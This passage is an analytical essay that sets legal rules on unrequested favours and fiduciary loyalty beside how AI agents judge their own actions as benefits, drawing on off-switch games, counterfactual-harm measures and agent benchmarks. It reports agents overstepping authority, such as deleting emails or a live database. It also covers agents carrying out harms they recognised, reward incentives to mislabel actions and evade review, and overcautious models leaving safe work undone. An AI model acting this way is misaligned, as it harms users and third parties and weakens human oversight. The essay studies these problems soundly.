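Section 107 of the German Civil Code is close to a benefit-burden rule for people. Children aged seven to seventeen need the consent of their legal representative, normally a parent, for any transaction that isn't purely to their legal advantage. If a child makes such a contract without consent, it remains pending until the parents approve or reject it.

Whether the deal is a good one makes no difference. A child may accept €100 as a present but can't alone make a binding contract to buy a €1,000 bicycle for €100, because the contract imposes a duty to pay. Gifts of property are harder to classify, since ownership brings its own duties. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has ruled on several kinds since 2004.

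| What the child receives | Does a parent have to consent? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Land with ordinary property taxes | No | The taxes are usually small, and income from the land normally covers them |
| Land that secures someone else's loan | No | The lender can take the land but nothing else the child owns |
| Land with a tenant | Yes | The child takes on a landlord's duties |
| A flat in a jointly owned building | Yes | The child owes a share of the building's costs |

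These results protect the child's other savings, which a landlord's duties can use up but a loan secured on land cannot. They can look odd in economic terms, because land that secures a large loan may be worth nothing, while a flat with a good tenant may bring in a steady income.

Property tax is also a legal duty, but the German court disregards it because such a minor burden could never justify a guardian in refusing the gift. The benefit-burden rule needs a similar threshold for trivial burdens. The court applied its threshold to the whole type of burden, so nobody has to work out whether a particular child can afford the tax.

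Section 107 suits people whose judgement the law doesn't trust, because they can apply it without judging what anything is worth. A child, a shopkeeper or a judge can usually tell from a contract whether it obliges the child to do something. But the child can't accept even an excellent bargain alone. Section 110 relaxes this by making a purchase binding if the child pays in full out of pocket money. A user could give an agent a weekly allowance, which would limit the possible loss without requiring every purchase to be beneficial.

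However, the section protects only the child. If a man gives his niece €50,000 that he owes his creditors, she gains a pure legal advantage, and the creditors need other laws to get the money back.

### Helping a neighbour who is away

Suppose a pipe bursts in an empty house, and a neighbour shuts off the water and pays a plumber €300. Countries whose private law draws on Roman law have rules for people who manage someone else's affairs unasked. In Germany, the neighbour must act in the owner's interest and follow the owner's actual or presumed wishes. If she does, the owner has to repay the €300.

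Someone who steps in to protect another person's property must notify the owner as soon as she can and, unless delay would be dangerous, wait for the owner's decision. She may therefore stop a flood at once, but she should ask before replacing the bathroom.

Courts usually infer an owner's presumed wishes from the owner's interests, but any wishes the neighbour knows about take priority, even if they are unreasonable. If she knows or should know that the owner doesn't want her to intervene, she is liable for any damage that results, however careful she is. But the owner's objection doesn't count if she performs a duty of the owner's that must be performed in time in the public interest. And if she acts to avert an imminent danger, she is liable only for intentional or grossly negligent mistakes.

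Under French law, the helper must take reasonable care and must also continue until the owner can take over. An AI agent that cancelled its user's hotel booking to get a better price, then stopped before booking another room, would breach the duty to continue.

Model rules that European scholars published in 2009 go further. Under them, a helper has no reasonable ground for acting if she had a reasonable opportunity to discover the owner's wishes and didn't take it. For software, this would rule out most favours the user didn't request, since an agent can usually reach them in a second.

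English law has traditionally done less for volunteers. In *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance* (1886), Lord Justice Bowen said that people who spend money preserving someone else's property generally can't claim the money back. He thought people should not have liabilities forced on them behind their backs, any more than benefits against their will.

### When the helper stands to gain

The neighbour in these examples gets her money back but makes no profit. Different rules apply to fiduciaries, such as trustees, company directors and solicitors, who are legally bound to act loyally in another's interest. A fiduciary who profits from the position must hand over the profit unless the person he serves gave fully informed consent to his keeping it.

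The rule goes back to *Keech v. Sandford*, a short ruling from 1726 (Casemine). A trustee held the lease of a market's profits for a child. When the lease was ending, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, because he could rely only on the tenant's promise and a child couldn't make a binding one. The trustee then took a new lease for himself.

The Lord Chancellor held that the trustee should have let the lease run out rather than take it himself, though he did not accuse the trustee of fraud. He ordered the trustee to transfer the lease to the child, along with the profits since the renewal. He admitted that it might seem hard for the trustee to be the only person in the world who couldn't have the lease. But he thought few trustees would try very hard to renew a lease for someone else if they could take it themselves when the landlord refused.

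In the House of Lords case *Phipps v Boardman* (1966), which lawyers usually cite as *Boardman v Phipps* (1967), the trust gained from the start, whereas the child in *Keech* gained nothing from the new lease until the court intervened. The trust owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a struggling textile company. Thomas Boardman, the trust's solicitor, and Tom Phipps, a member of the family, represented the trust at the company's annual meeting, where they tried and failed to get Phipps elected as a director. Boardman then suggested that somebody should buy control of the company.

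One of the trustees, an accountant named Fox, would not consider letting the trust buy the shares "under any circumstances". vLex's *Phipps v Boardman*, an extract from the earlier appeal judgment, records that the trust had no power to buy them anyway. Boardman and Phipps therefore bid with their own money. Fox later testified that he had been "only too glad", because he preferred friendly owners to hostile ones. Boardman and Phipps took control, sold some of the company's assets and paid out cash to the shareholders. The trust gained about £47,000 and the two men about £75,000.

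Phipps's brother John, who was entitled to five-eighteenths of the trust, sued for the same share of their profit. The House of Lords decided in his favour by three votes to two. His share of the profit came to about £21,000, before deducting a generous allowance for the two men's work.

Boardman and Phipps had acted openly, but they had used information and an opportunity that came to them while they represented the trust. They had not obtained fully informed consent from the family, and one of the three trustees, who was over 80 and suffering from senility, took no part in the trust's affairs. Lord Cohen, one of the majority, added that the trustees might have asked Boardman whether to seek a court's permission to buy the shares, and that Boardman could hardly have given impartial advice while he hoped to buy them himself.

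The UK Supreme Court refused to relax the rule in *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025). The case concerned businessmen who had taken over the work of recovering a dead Georgian tycoon's assets for his family, an opportunity that belonged to the firms they worked for. They made a net profit of $179 million. The trial judge let them keep a quarter for their work and skill, and ordered them to pay over the remaining $134 million.

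The businessmen argued that they should be able to keep any profit they could have made without breaching their duty. The majority rejected this and confirmed that a fiduciary can't defend a profit by saying that the other person would have agreed if asked. Yet volunteers rely on this kind of reasoning. Rashi's explanation of *zakhin* and the neighbour's claim for the €300 both depend on what an absent person would have wanted. English courts reject such arguments once the helper has made a profit. According to a UK Supreme Court summary, all seven judges dismissed the appeal, though for different reasons. Lord Leggatt, for example, thought that the law already required a causal link between the breach and the profit, and that the facts satisfied this requirement.

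German law doesn't always bar someone with a conflict of interest from acting for another person. An agent normally can't make a contract with himself on another's behalf, but courts make an exception for transactions that are purely advantageous to the person he represents. Parents can therefore give money to their five-year-old and accept it in the child's name. They have nothing to gain from the gift, so a court has little to investigate.

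### Sole interest or best interest?

The usual defence of the strict rule applies even to honest fiduciaries. Lord Herschell wrote in 1896 that fiduciaries, being human, are in danger of being "swayed by interest rather than by duty". A fiduciary may also be the main witness to whether the deal was a good one. Lord Eldon, then Lord Chancellor, concluded in 1803 that in most cases "no Court is equal to the examination and ascertainment of the truth".

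*Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* (Langbein, 2005) argues that this was a fair description of Eldon's own court but is out of date. In Eldon's time, lawyers had to write all their questions for witnesses before seeing any of the answers, and nobody could cross-examine the witnesses at a trial. Courts can now demand documents and question witnesses in person, while professional trustees keep detailed records and have wider duties to disclose them. Langbein also finds the old argument illogical, because the possibility that some trustees will hide their wrongdoing is a poor reason for refusing to examine the conduct of one who hid nothing.

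The strict rule can also harm the people it protects. In an Illinois case from 1955, a landowner died 15 days before the planting season. Her trustee already farmed the land as her tenant, and he renewed the lease to himself because he thought it was too late to find another suitable tenant. The trust lost nothing, but the court made him hand over his profit from the crop. Langbein concludes that a trustee in this position has to let the land lie idle. He makes a similar criticism of *Boardman*, where the trust would have been worse off if the two men had done nothing.

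Langbein would keep the presumption against the trustee but let him rebut it by proving that he acted prudently and in the beneficiaries' best interest. A court would judge this by what a prudent trustee would have thought at the time, not by how things turned out. If the trustee could sensibly have asked a court for approval beforehand, he would also pay the reasonable legal costs of a beneficiary who challenged him. American courts already apply a best-interest test when trustees ask in advance, and Langbein expects professional trustees to keep asking because a judgment after the event is riskier for them.

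Melanie Leslie, another American law professor, defended the strict rule, partly because beneficiaries often can't monitor a trustee closely. The Supreme Court's majority in *Rukhadze* worried about deterrence, because a fiduciary who knows he will lose the profit has less reason to be disloyal than one who hopes to persuade a judge to let him keep it.

AI agents would strengthen Langbein's argument about records, since software can log every offer it compares. However, his defence works only if somebody brings a case. A dispute over a family's land may justify the cost of lawyers and expert witnesses, but hardly anyone will sue because an agent overpaid by €50. For small purchases, a flat ban on undisclosed profits would protect users better than a right to argue about their best interest in court.

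### Whose agent is an AI agent?

An AI agent can't profit from its choices, but the company behind it can. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to buy a phonograph for less than $450. The agent buys one for $350, although another shop sells the identical model for $300. It may have preferred the first shop because values it acquired in training favored that shop's stand against animal cruelty, or because the agent's maker has a deal with the shop.

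The user paid $100 less than the limit for the phonograph, so an AI could easily classify the purchase as a benefit. But human agents owe their principal a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the principal's interests ahead of their own. Desai and Riedl mention a shopping service that earns a 20 per cent commission. If both shops paid that rate, the company would earn $70 from the more expensive phonograph and $60 from the cheaper one, so it would make an extra $10 when its user spent an extra $50.

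The user may not be the person the agent serves. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, in the February 2025 version, put the platform's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third. In one example, a shop's AI assistant declines to sell a customer a competitor's product and steers the conversation back to the shop's own products, as a human shop assistant might be expected to. Desai and Riedl point out that such software is legally the agent of the company that deploys it, which a user who thinks of it as "my agent" may not realise.

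Many developers train models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Desai and Riedl would add loyalty to the user and disclosure of whether an agent is acting on a user's behalf. They would limit that loyalty, so an agent should still refuse to help its user defame someone. They use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve rather than applying it directly to software, because they fear that treating software as a legal person would let companies escape responsibility for it. Air Canada made a similar attempt when it argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024.

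Other scholars disagree about how closely AI systems can be compared to human agents. Noam Kolt argues that the usual ways of controlling people who act for others, such as incentives, monitoring and penalties, may work poorly on systems that make opaque decisions very fast. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2025) would give sufficiently advanced AI systems some legal rights of their own, an approach Desai and Riedl want to avoid.

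Desai and Riedl are fairly optimistic about third parties because they expect the permission checks in other companies' software to stop most agents from overreaching. That protection failed on Andrew's gym waitlist, where the software did not enforce other people's bookings and the stranger needed the agent to respect them.

Agency law lets agents make some choices without asking. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant whose boss tells them to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to do so, because it was reasonable to believe the boss would agree. The test is whether the choice falls within the task, not whether it turns out to benefit the boss. By this standard, an agent told to book a train may choose the seat, but an agent without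 that instruction can't justify buying a ticket by pointing to its low price.

### Claiming a refund

Rules that let people benefit others without being asked depend little on the helper's opinion of what is good for the recipient. They apply narrow tests, such as whether a gift imposes a duty or whether a neighbour had time to ask. They usually let the recipient refuse, although ibn Adret's freed slave could not. Under Talmudic law, a favour can also fail because it harms others, and under German law, a helper who damages a third party's property can't excuse it by saying that the owner of the house wanted help.

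Suppose an airline owes a passenger €250 for a long delay, and her agent claims the money without asking her. This is about as safe as an unrequested favour can be, because she gains money the law already entitles her to, takes on no new duty and can decline the payment, while the airline loses only what it owes. If the airline offers a €300 voucher instead, the agent should ask her first, because accepting it may mean giving up the cash. And if the agent's maker wants to keep a quarter of the €250, it needs her informed consent before the agent files the claim, even though she would have received nothing without the claim.

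## Can an AI be trusted to judge that its own action is a benefit?

The passenger's refund is an easy case because the law specifies what the airline owes her. Most favours have no such benchmark. Before an AI can call one a benefit, it has to decide what to compare the outcome with and then predict the outcome, and it can go wrong at either step.

### Better off than when?

Suppose a housing office pays a tenant €200 a month for six months after she loses her job, and its AI then ends the payments on schedule. She now gets €200 a month less than before, but she has received everything the office promised her, and she is €1,200 better off than if the scheme had never existed. If the AI compares her situation with last month, it finds a burden and must send the decision to a caseworker under the benefit-burden rule. If it compares her situation with what she was promised, or with having no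 scheme at all, it finds no burden. More data won't settle which baseline is right, since all three comparisons are accurate.

The tenant relies on the money, which is a reason to compare her position now with her position last month. But if ending temporary help always required a review, offices would have a reason not to offer it.

Philosophers often define an action as harming someone if she would have been better off without it. On this counterfactual account, ending the payments harms the tenant, even though she had no claim to a seventh payment, because they would have continued if the AI had done nothing.

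The counterfactual definition also makes it hard to distinguish harming someone from failing to benefit them. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a story in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so by this definition Batman harmed him, which seems wrong. Calling it harm seems more plausible if Robin is Batman's caddy and has received new clubs every season. Similarly, a diner who leaves no tip arguably harms a waiter in the United States, but not in a country where waiters don't expect one.

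Another difficulty arises when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the same harm. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have, Bob would have lost them anyway, so by the definition Alice did him no harm. Similarly, suppose one program wrongly refuses a housing application because of the applicant's income, and a second would otherwise have wrongly refused it because of her address. The first refusal leaves her no worse off than she would have been, so an AI using this definition could call it harmless.

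### Harm as a quantity

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) put the counterfactual account in a form an AI can calculate. Someone first specifies a default action, such as giving no treatment. Any other action harms a person by the amount it leaves them worse off than the default would have, or by zero if it leaves them no worse off. If U(*a*) is how well off the person is after action *a*, and U(*d*) is how well off they would have been after the default, the expected harm is E[max(0, U(*d*) − U(*a*))], where E is the average over everything that might happen. The expected benefit is E[max(0, U(*a*) − U(*d*))]. Subtracting the expected harm from the expected benefit gives the ordinary difference in expected wellbeing between the action and the default.

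Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent.

| Out of 100 patients | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |
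| Net lives saved | 30 | 30 |

The forecast version of the benefit-burden rule depends only on expected wellbeing, so it would let an AI give either treatment without review. Richens and colleagues' measure distinguishes the two, because only the second treatment kills people who would have lived. They propose that an AI should give harm extra weight, which would lead it to choose the first.

But to calculate the harm, the AI has to know how each treatment works, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. A trial of either treatment would show 80 survivors among 100 treated patients and 50 among 100 untreated ones. Those figures alone are consistent with the treatment having killed anywhere from 0 to 20 patients who would otherwise have lived.

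Another of their examples is closer to a personal agent's work. Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment. An AI that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 would become a loss of $2,000. One that also penalises variation in the return never chooses the guaranteed $10, and may even cancel the investment, because it treats market swings as if it had caused them. An AI that penalises harm, with Alice's original investment as the default, never reduces her expected return. Depending on how much weight it gives to harm, it takes the $10 or enlarges the investment.

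Beckers and colleagues use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when another action could have led to a better one. Their example is a self-driving car that is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car. Its designers assume that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob less badly than the collision would have.

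If the default is that Bob stays unhurt, the car harmed him. The manufacturer can reply that the only alternative was worse. But Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have swerved around the obstacle. If he is right, the manufacturer's defence fails because there was a third option. An AI's judgement of its own action therefore depends on which alternatives it considered, as well as on its baseline. For example, an agent that never considers messaging its user will conclude that acting alone was its best option.

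Both definitions can handle the double theft by holding fixed that Eve stole nothing. But Beckers and colleagues object that the definition from Richens and colleagues lets the analyst choose which causal paths to count, which leaves room to tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply with the case of an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier, and a second one would have killed him if the officer had tried. Richens's team thinks the officer did no harm, but his inaction counts as harmful under the Beckers team's definition.

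Neither team gives a general method for choosing the default, and both see this flexibility as an advantage. It is one in court, where Bob and the manufacturer can argue over which default to use. But an AI that picks its own default can make many burdens count as benefits, and the mistake won't show up in the formula.

### Disputes since 2022

Several statisticians have objected to using counterfactual harm in medicine. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, called a closely related approach by Judea Pearl and others "dangerously misguided". According to *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), when the outcome at stake is death, a policy chosen by the counterfactual approach will generally let more people die. Bradley's objection to giving harms extra weight also applies to whole populations. Suppose a treatment saves 30 patients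 in 100 and kills 5 who would have lived. An AI that counted each harm seven times would withhold it, because the 5 deaths would count as 35, which is more than the 30 lives saved. As a result, 25 more patients in every 100 would die. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, argue that the counterfactual approach and the ordinary one lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

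*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an action's "harm rate" as the share of people it leaves worse off than the alternative would have. This rate can be high even when the action is better on average, so an AI that checks only the average could make a large minority of its users worse off and still judge every one of its actions to be a benefit.

*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) uses an invented tuberculosis example to show that counting how many people gain or lose also has a problem. Without treatment, one patient in six dies within a year and the others keep a dormant infection. Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with a highly resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant infection.

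At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. An AI that moved patients from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones could call each step a benefit and still leave most of them worse off than with no treatment. Richens and colleagues' measure avoids this problem because it counts the size of each gain and loss. A personal agent that makes many small changes should also keep comparing the result with its user's position before the first change.

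### What asking is worth

Even with the right baseline, an AI can be wrong about what its action will do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the value of asking first as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is designed to benefit the human but is uncertain what would benefit her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human allows the action when its value to her, U, is positive, and otherwise switches the robot off.

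If U is the action's value to the human, acting at once is worth E[U] and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the human to decide is worth E[max(U, 0)], because she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones. Waiting is never worth less than either alternative, so a robot that trusts the human's judgement has nothing to gain by bypassing her.

Suppose an agent can lock up its user's savings for a year to earn more interest, and that this is worth +10 to nine users in ten and −30 to the tenth, who needs the money sooner. Acting without asking is worth an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. Asking first raises the average to 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the tenth user says no. The table also includes an agent that is wrongly certain that the action is worth +10, and an action with the odds reversed.

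| Case | Act at once | Do nothing | Ask first | Gain from asking | Benefit-burden rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 with chance 0.9, −30 with chance 0.1 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 3 | No review |
| The same action, as an AI certain of +10 sees it | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | No review |
| +10 with chance 0.1, −30 with chance 0.9 | −26 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Review |

Under the rule, the AI needs no review in the first case, where asking gains 3, but needs one in the last, where asking gains only 1 because the AI could have dropped the idea. Skipping the review in the first case is right only if the review's drawbacks outweigh the gain of 3. The earlier model gives the same threshold, because a reviewer who catches every mistake removes a 10 per cent chance of losing 30.

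A bigger benefit wouldn't change this. If nine users in ten gained 1,000 instead of 10, asking first would still gain an average of 3 per user by avoiding the loss to the tenth. The forecast version of the rule makes an AI's freedom to act depend on whether the action is good on average, but it should depend on how much harm the action does when it goes wrong.

The agent that is wrongly certain of +10 doesn't account for this gain. It calculates that asking and acting have the same value, so even a trivial drawback to asking will make it act. A user can't safely let such an agent decide whether a question is worth asking.

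These results depend most on the human judging correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Smaller mistakes matter too. If the user wrongly turned down a third of the good offers, she would lose 0.9 × 10 × ⅓ = 3, so asking would gain nothing. The human also has to know the relevant facts, which a reviewer at the agent's company may not.

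*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human makes mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. But an agent that is unsure about everything will be of little use. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes work by Milli and others showing that an AI with a good understanding of what people want can serve imperfect humans better than one that follows their instructions literally. This is the best argument for letting an AI do favours without review, but it depends on the AI having that understanding.

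Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note another limit of their model: the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. The model also has no penalty for asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) penalizes the AI for asking and the human for checking. In one of its cases, an AI that asks about everything does worse than one that asks only about risky proposals, partly because the human can no longer tell from its questions which proposals are risky, so she may stop good ones.

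The original game has only one human, so it doesn't cover effects on anyone else. A user who judges perfectly what is good for him might still approve an action that leaves a stranger without a place in a gym class.

### Rewarded for the wrong label

The robot in the game has no reason to distort its estimates, because its only goal is the human's good. Developers don't know how to reliably give an agent this goal, and they often train agents by rewarding results such as finished tasks. Suppose an agent earns one point for each task it finishes and sends any action it calls a burden to reviewers, who approve 80 per cent of the doubtful ones. Calling a doubtful action a burden then earns 0.8 points on average, while calling it a benefit earns a full point. Training reinforces whatever earns more, so the agent will tend to learn to call doubtful actions benefits, even without any intention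 to deceive.

A trustee who profits from his own decisions has a similar conflict of interest, but courts can take away his profit. A developer could deduct points for wrong labels. If auditors checked 5 per cent of the unreviewed actions, the deduction would have to exceed the points for four finished tasks to outweigh the 0.2 points a wrong label gains. The auditors would also have to recognise wrong labels, which is hard when people like help that harms them, such as flattery.

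This argument is theoretical, and the size of the effect in real agents is uncertain. A developer that punished harm heavily might instead produce an agent that labels harmless errands as burdens and leaves them undone. A system trained to avoid interruptions might also learn to evade the review, whether it labels its actions as benefits or burdens.

Asking an AI to justify calling its action a benefit is a weak safeguard. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), agents made risky decisions with a partner and then said who was responsible for the outcome. Their answers had little connection with how far they had compromised. Watching what an agent does helps more, but *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that an AI's behaviour gives outsiders only an approximate idea of what it believes about the harm it causes.

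### Models that see the harm and go ahead

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on third parties. In *SEAM*, they gave agents ordinary office errands that would hurt someone outside the conversation. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The booking page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and Mei's client record shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page contains a warning, so the agent has to connect the two facts.

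General-purpose models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi took the harmful action in 17.5 to 91.6 per cent of runs, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned first. When one sentence in the user's instruction mentioned the danger, the range fell to between 1.1 and 22 per cent. The models completed more than 90 per cent of matching harmless errands, so they weren't simply bad at the work.

Claude and GPT models did far better, causing harm in at most 3.6 per cent of runs. But three of the five versions tested finished only 24 to 66 per cent of the harmless errands. GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort finished 84 per cent of them and caused harm in 3.6 per cent of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 finished 78 per cent and caused no harm. So the best models can recognise many burdens on third parties, but they also leave some safe work undone.

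The weaker models could usually recognise the harms they carried out. When Zhou and colleagues showed models the same pages and asked whether to proceed, those that reasoned before answering said to stop in 90 to 97 per cent of the harmful cases. Acting as agents, these models still carried out 18 to 51 per cent of the harms, and in more than four-fifths of those cases they had answered "stop" when asked. One model booked an MRI scan for a patient with a pacemaker after noting that the scan was dangerous for that patient.

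Making an AI classify each action just before taking it may not fix this, because the AI may ignore facts it read earlier. Zhou and colleagues tried something similar with one DeepSeek model, pausing it at the final confirmation page to ask whether the action should go ahead. This cut harmful confirmations by only 5 percentage points without reasoning and 12 with it. The model often answered correctly if the key fact was on the current page, but rarely if it had read the fact earlier in an email.

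*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) found a similar gap on questions of permission. Ten models judged whether an agent should take a proposed action or ask the user first, then did the same tasks themselves with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when doing the tasks, and one model's rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. The models didn't see the proposed action in the second test, so some may have asked less because they chose a safer one. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference to the models' judgements. This suggests they may give too little weight to effects on third parties, although a result can be visible to people without harming them.

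People disagree about these cases too. Pochampally's three annotators, all computer science students, agreed unanimously on a label in only 79 of 156 scenarios. When the user hadn't asked for the action, the models became much less willing to approve it, but most annotators still thought the agent should act in 8 of 12 such scenarios. They may have seen some unrequested actions as welcome favours, so an agent that always asked first would annoy some users.

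### Harmless and still unauthorised

An AI can be right that an action does no harm and still have no authority to take it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, imagine a user, Emily, who asks her agent to suggest emails to archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already deleted some of the emails. They were only promotions, so Emily has lost nothing and has a tidier inbox. The forecast version of the benefit-burden rule would allow this, although she had asked only for suggestions and kept the decision for herself.

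Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which agents had exceeded their authority. Across 6,864 runs with four models, agents did so 19.2 per cent of the time. In matched tasks, they overstepped in 17.9 per cent of runs where doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8 per cent where it wouldn't. If the agents had been judging harm soundly, one would expect a much larger difference. More reasoning didn't help overall, as the rate was 19.3 per cent at low reasoning effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort.

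Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for agents that didn't. This doesn't prove that asking made them more careful, since the two groups of runs may have involved different tasks or models. But the result is consistent with the off-switch game, in which an agent with some doubt about its user's wishes is safer than one with none.

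### Letting someone else write the label

A defender of the rule can reply that the AI needn't judge benefits, because in the decision-type version someone else lists the favourable types of action in advance and the AI only has to follow the list. Models are good at this. When a written policy determined the right answer, the three models that Pochampally tested were 97.3 to 100 per cent accurate, with permitted and forbidden actions weighted equally.

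*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which tests whether coding agents stay within unstated limits, supports the same point. Stating the limits in the instructions would have spoiled the test, because the agents could then have checked their actions against the text instead of working out what the user wanted. A company that wants a safe agent benefits from making the task easier in this way.

A list works best for decisions with few possible outcomes, such as grants and insurers' approvals, where it can also specify the baseline. For example, a housing law could say that ending a payment on the date given in the award letter is not an adverse decision but ending it earlier is, so the AI would only have to compare two dates.

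Personal agents are harder to cover with permission rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the day's goals required. The permission categories were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data. The first three each included both necessary and excessive actions, so a user who allowed all spending would allow excessive purchases, and a user who blocked it would also block necessary ones.

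A list that sorts actions by type also misses harms that come from a combination of facts. Almost anyone would list booking a spa session as harmless, but it could harm Mei because she is pregnant. A clinic or spa could require a person to confirm any booking for a client with a medical note, but only if someone had anticipated the problem.

The list also gives little protection if the AI decides which entry applies. Andrew's agent presented its cancellation as a favour, but the gym's booking software received a command to cancel another member's place. If the label is attached to that command, and the software holds the command until a person approves it, the agent's description of its action no longer matters.

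## Would another test decide better what needs review?

A gym's software can hold a command until a person approves it, but somebody has to choose which commands to hold. The benefit-burden rule bases that choice on who gains. Organisations that run AI more often ask whether they can undo the action, how much is at stake, how sure the AI is, or whether someone agreed beforehand.

### What can be undone

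Companies that build agents rely heavily on reversibility. In 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Li and colleagues cite the case as a reason to check before irreversible actions.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to prefer actions that are easy to reverse and that disturb users and non-users as little as possible. In one example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The assistant should offer to show the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. An agent can sometimes make an action safe by changing it like this, whereas a simple test would only have sent the action to a person for review.

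Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a similar position. It acknowledges that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on a long task, and encourages Claude to keep working while making its choices clear and reversible. But it asks for special caution before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the time.

Such pauses might be rare. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions that agents took through its public API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73 per cent seemed to have a human involved in some way, and 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

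Claude had to infer all this from limited context. Nearly half of the activity was also software engineering, where programmers keep old versions of their work. An agent that books, buys and sends messages would presumably take more irreversible actions. Longer tasks also give it more chances to do so. If each action independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, about a third of 50-action tasks would include at least one irreversible action.

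The test fails when the organisation can reverse a decision but the person affected can't recover from it. An insurer can overturn its refusal of a scan, but the tumour that the scan would have found keeps growing in the meantime. Favourable decisions can cause the same problem. When the department overpaid Carer's Allowance, it reversed the overpayments by demanding the money back, which left carers in debt.

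### How much is at stake

Canada's federal government uses the stakes of a decision to determine when a human must make it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts automated systems into four levels of impact. Systems at Levels I and II may make decisions without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The levels also reflect reversibility, as the effects of a decision are usually brief and reversible at Level I and irreversible and perpetual at Level IV.

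Departments work out the level with a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points, and a system that scores more than half of them reaches Level III. A department that earns at least 60 of the 75 points for safeguards can deduct 15 per cent of the risk score. Suppose a housing system scores 95 risk points, or 56 per cent. With the deduction, its score falls to about 81, or 48 per cent, which puts it at Level II, where it can decide alone.

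The questionnaire also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one. A department that never investigated a risk can therefore score better than one that looked and found it.

The level applies to the whole system, so a housing system at Level II could refuse applications on its own, while one at Level III could not even grant them on its own. Canada does treat refusals differently at the higher levels, where a person who is denied a benefit or service must get an individual explanation. The directive also applies when a system helps an officer make the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, so a department can't avoid it by having an officer sign off. Draft amendments from November 2024, set out in GCcollab's *Text changes to the Directive*, would require departments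 to record each time a person overrides a system, which would help show whether officers ever disagree with it.

European rules follow the same principle less mechanically. The EU's AI Act requires oversight of high-risk systems that matches their risk, autonomy and context. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), wants more formal and fail-safe oversight where automated decisions seriously threaten people's rights, and accepts lighter checks elsewhere.

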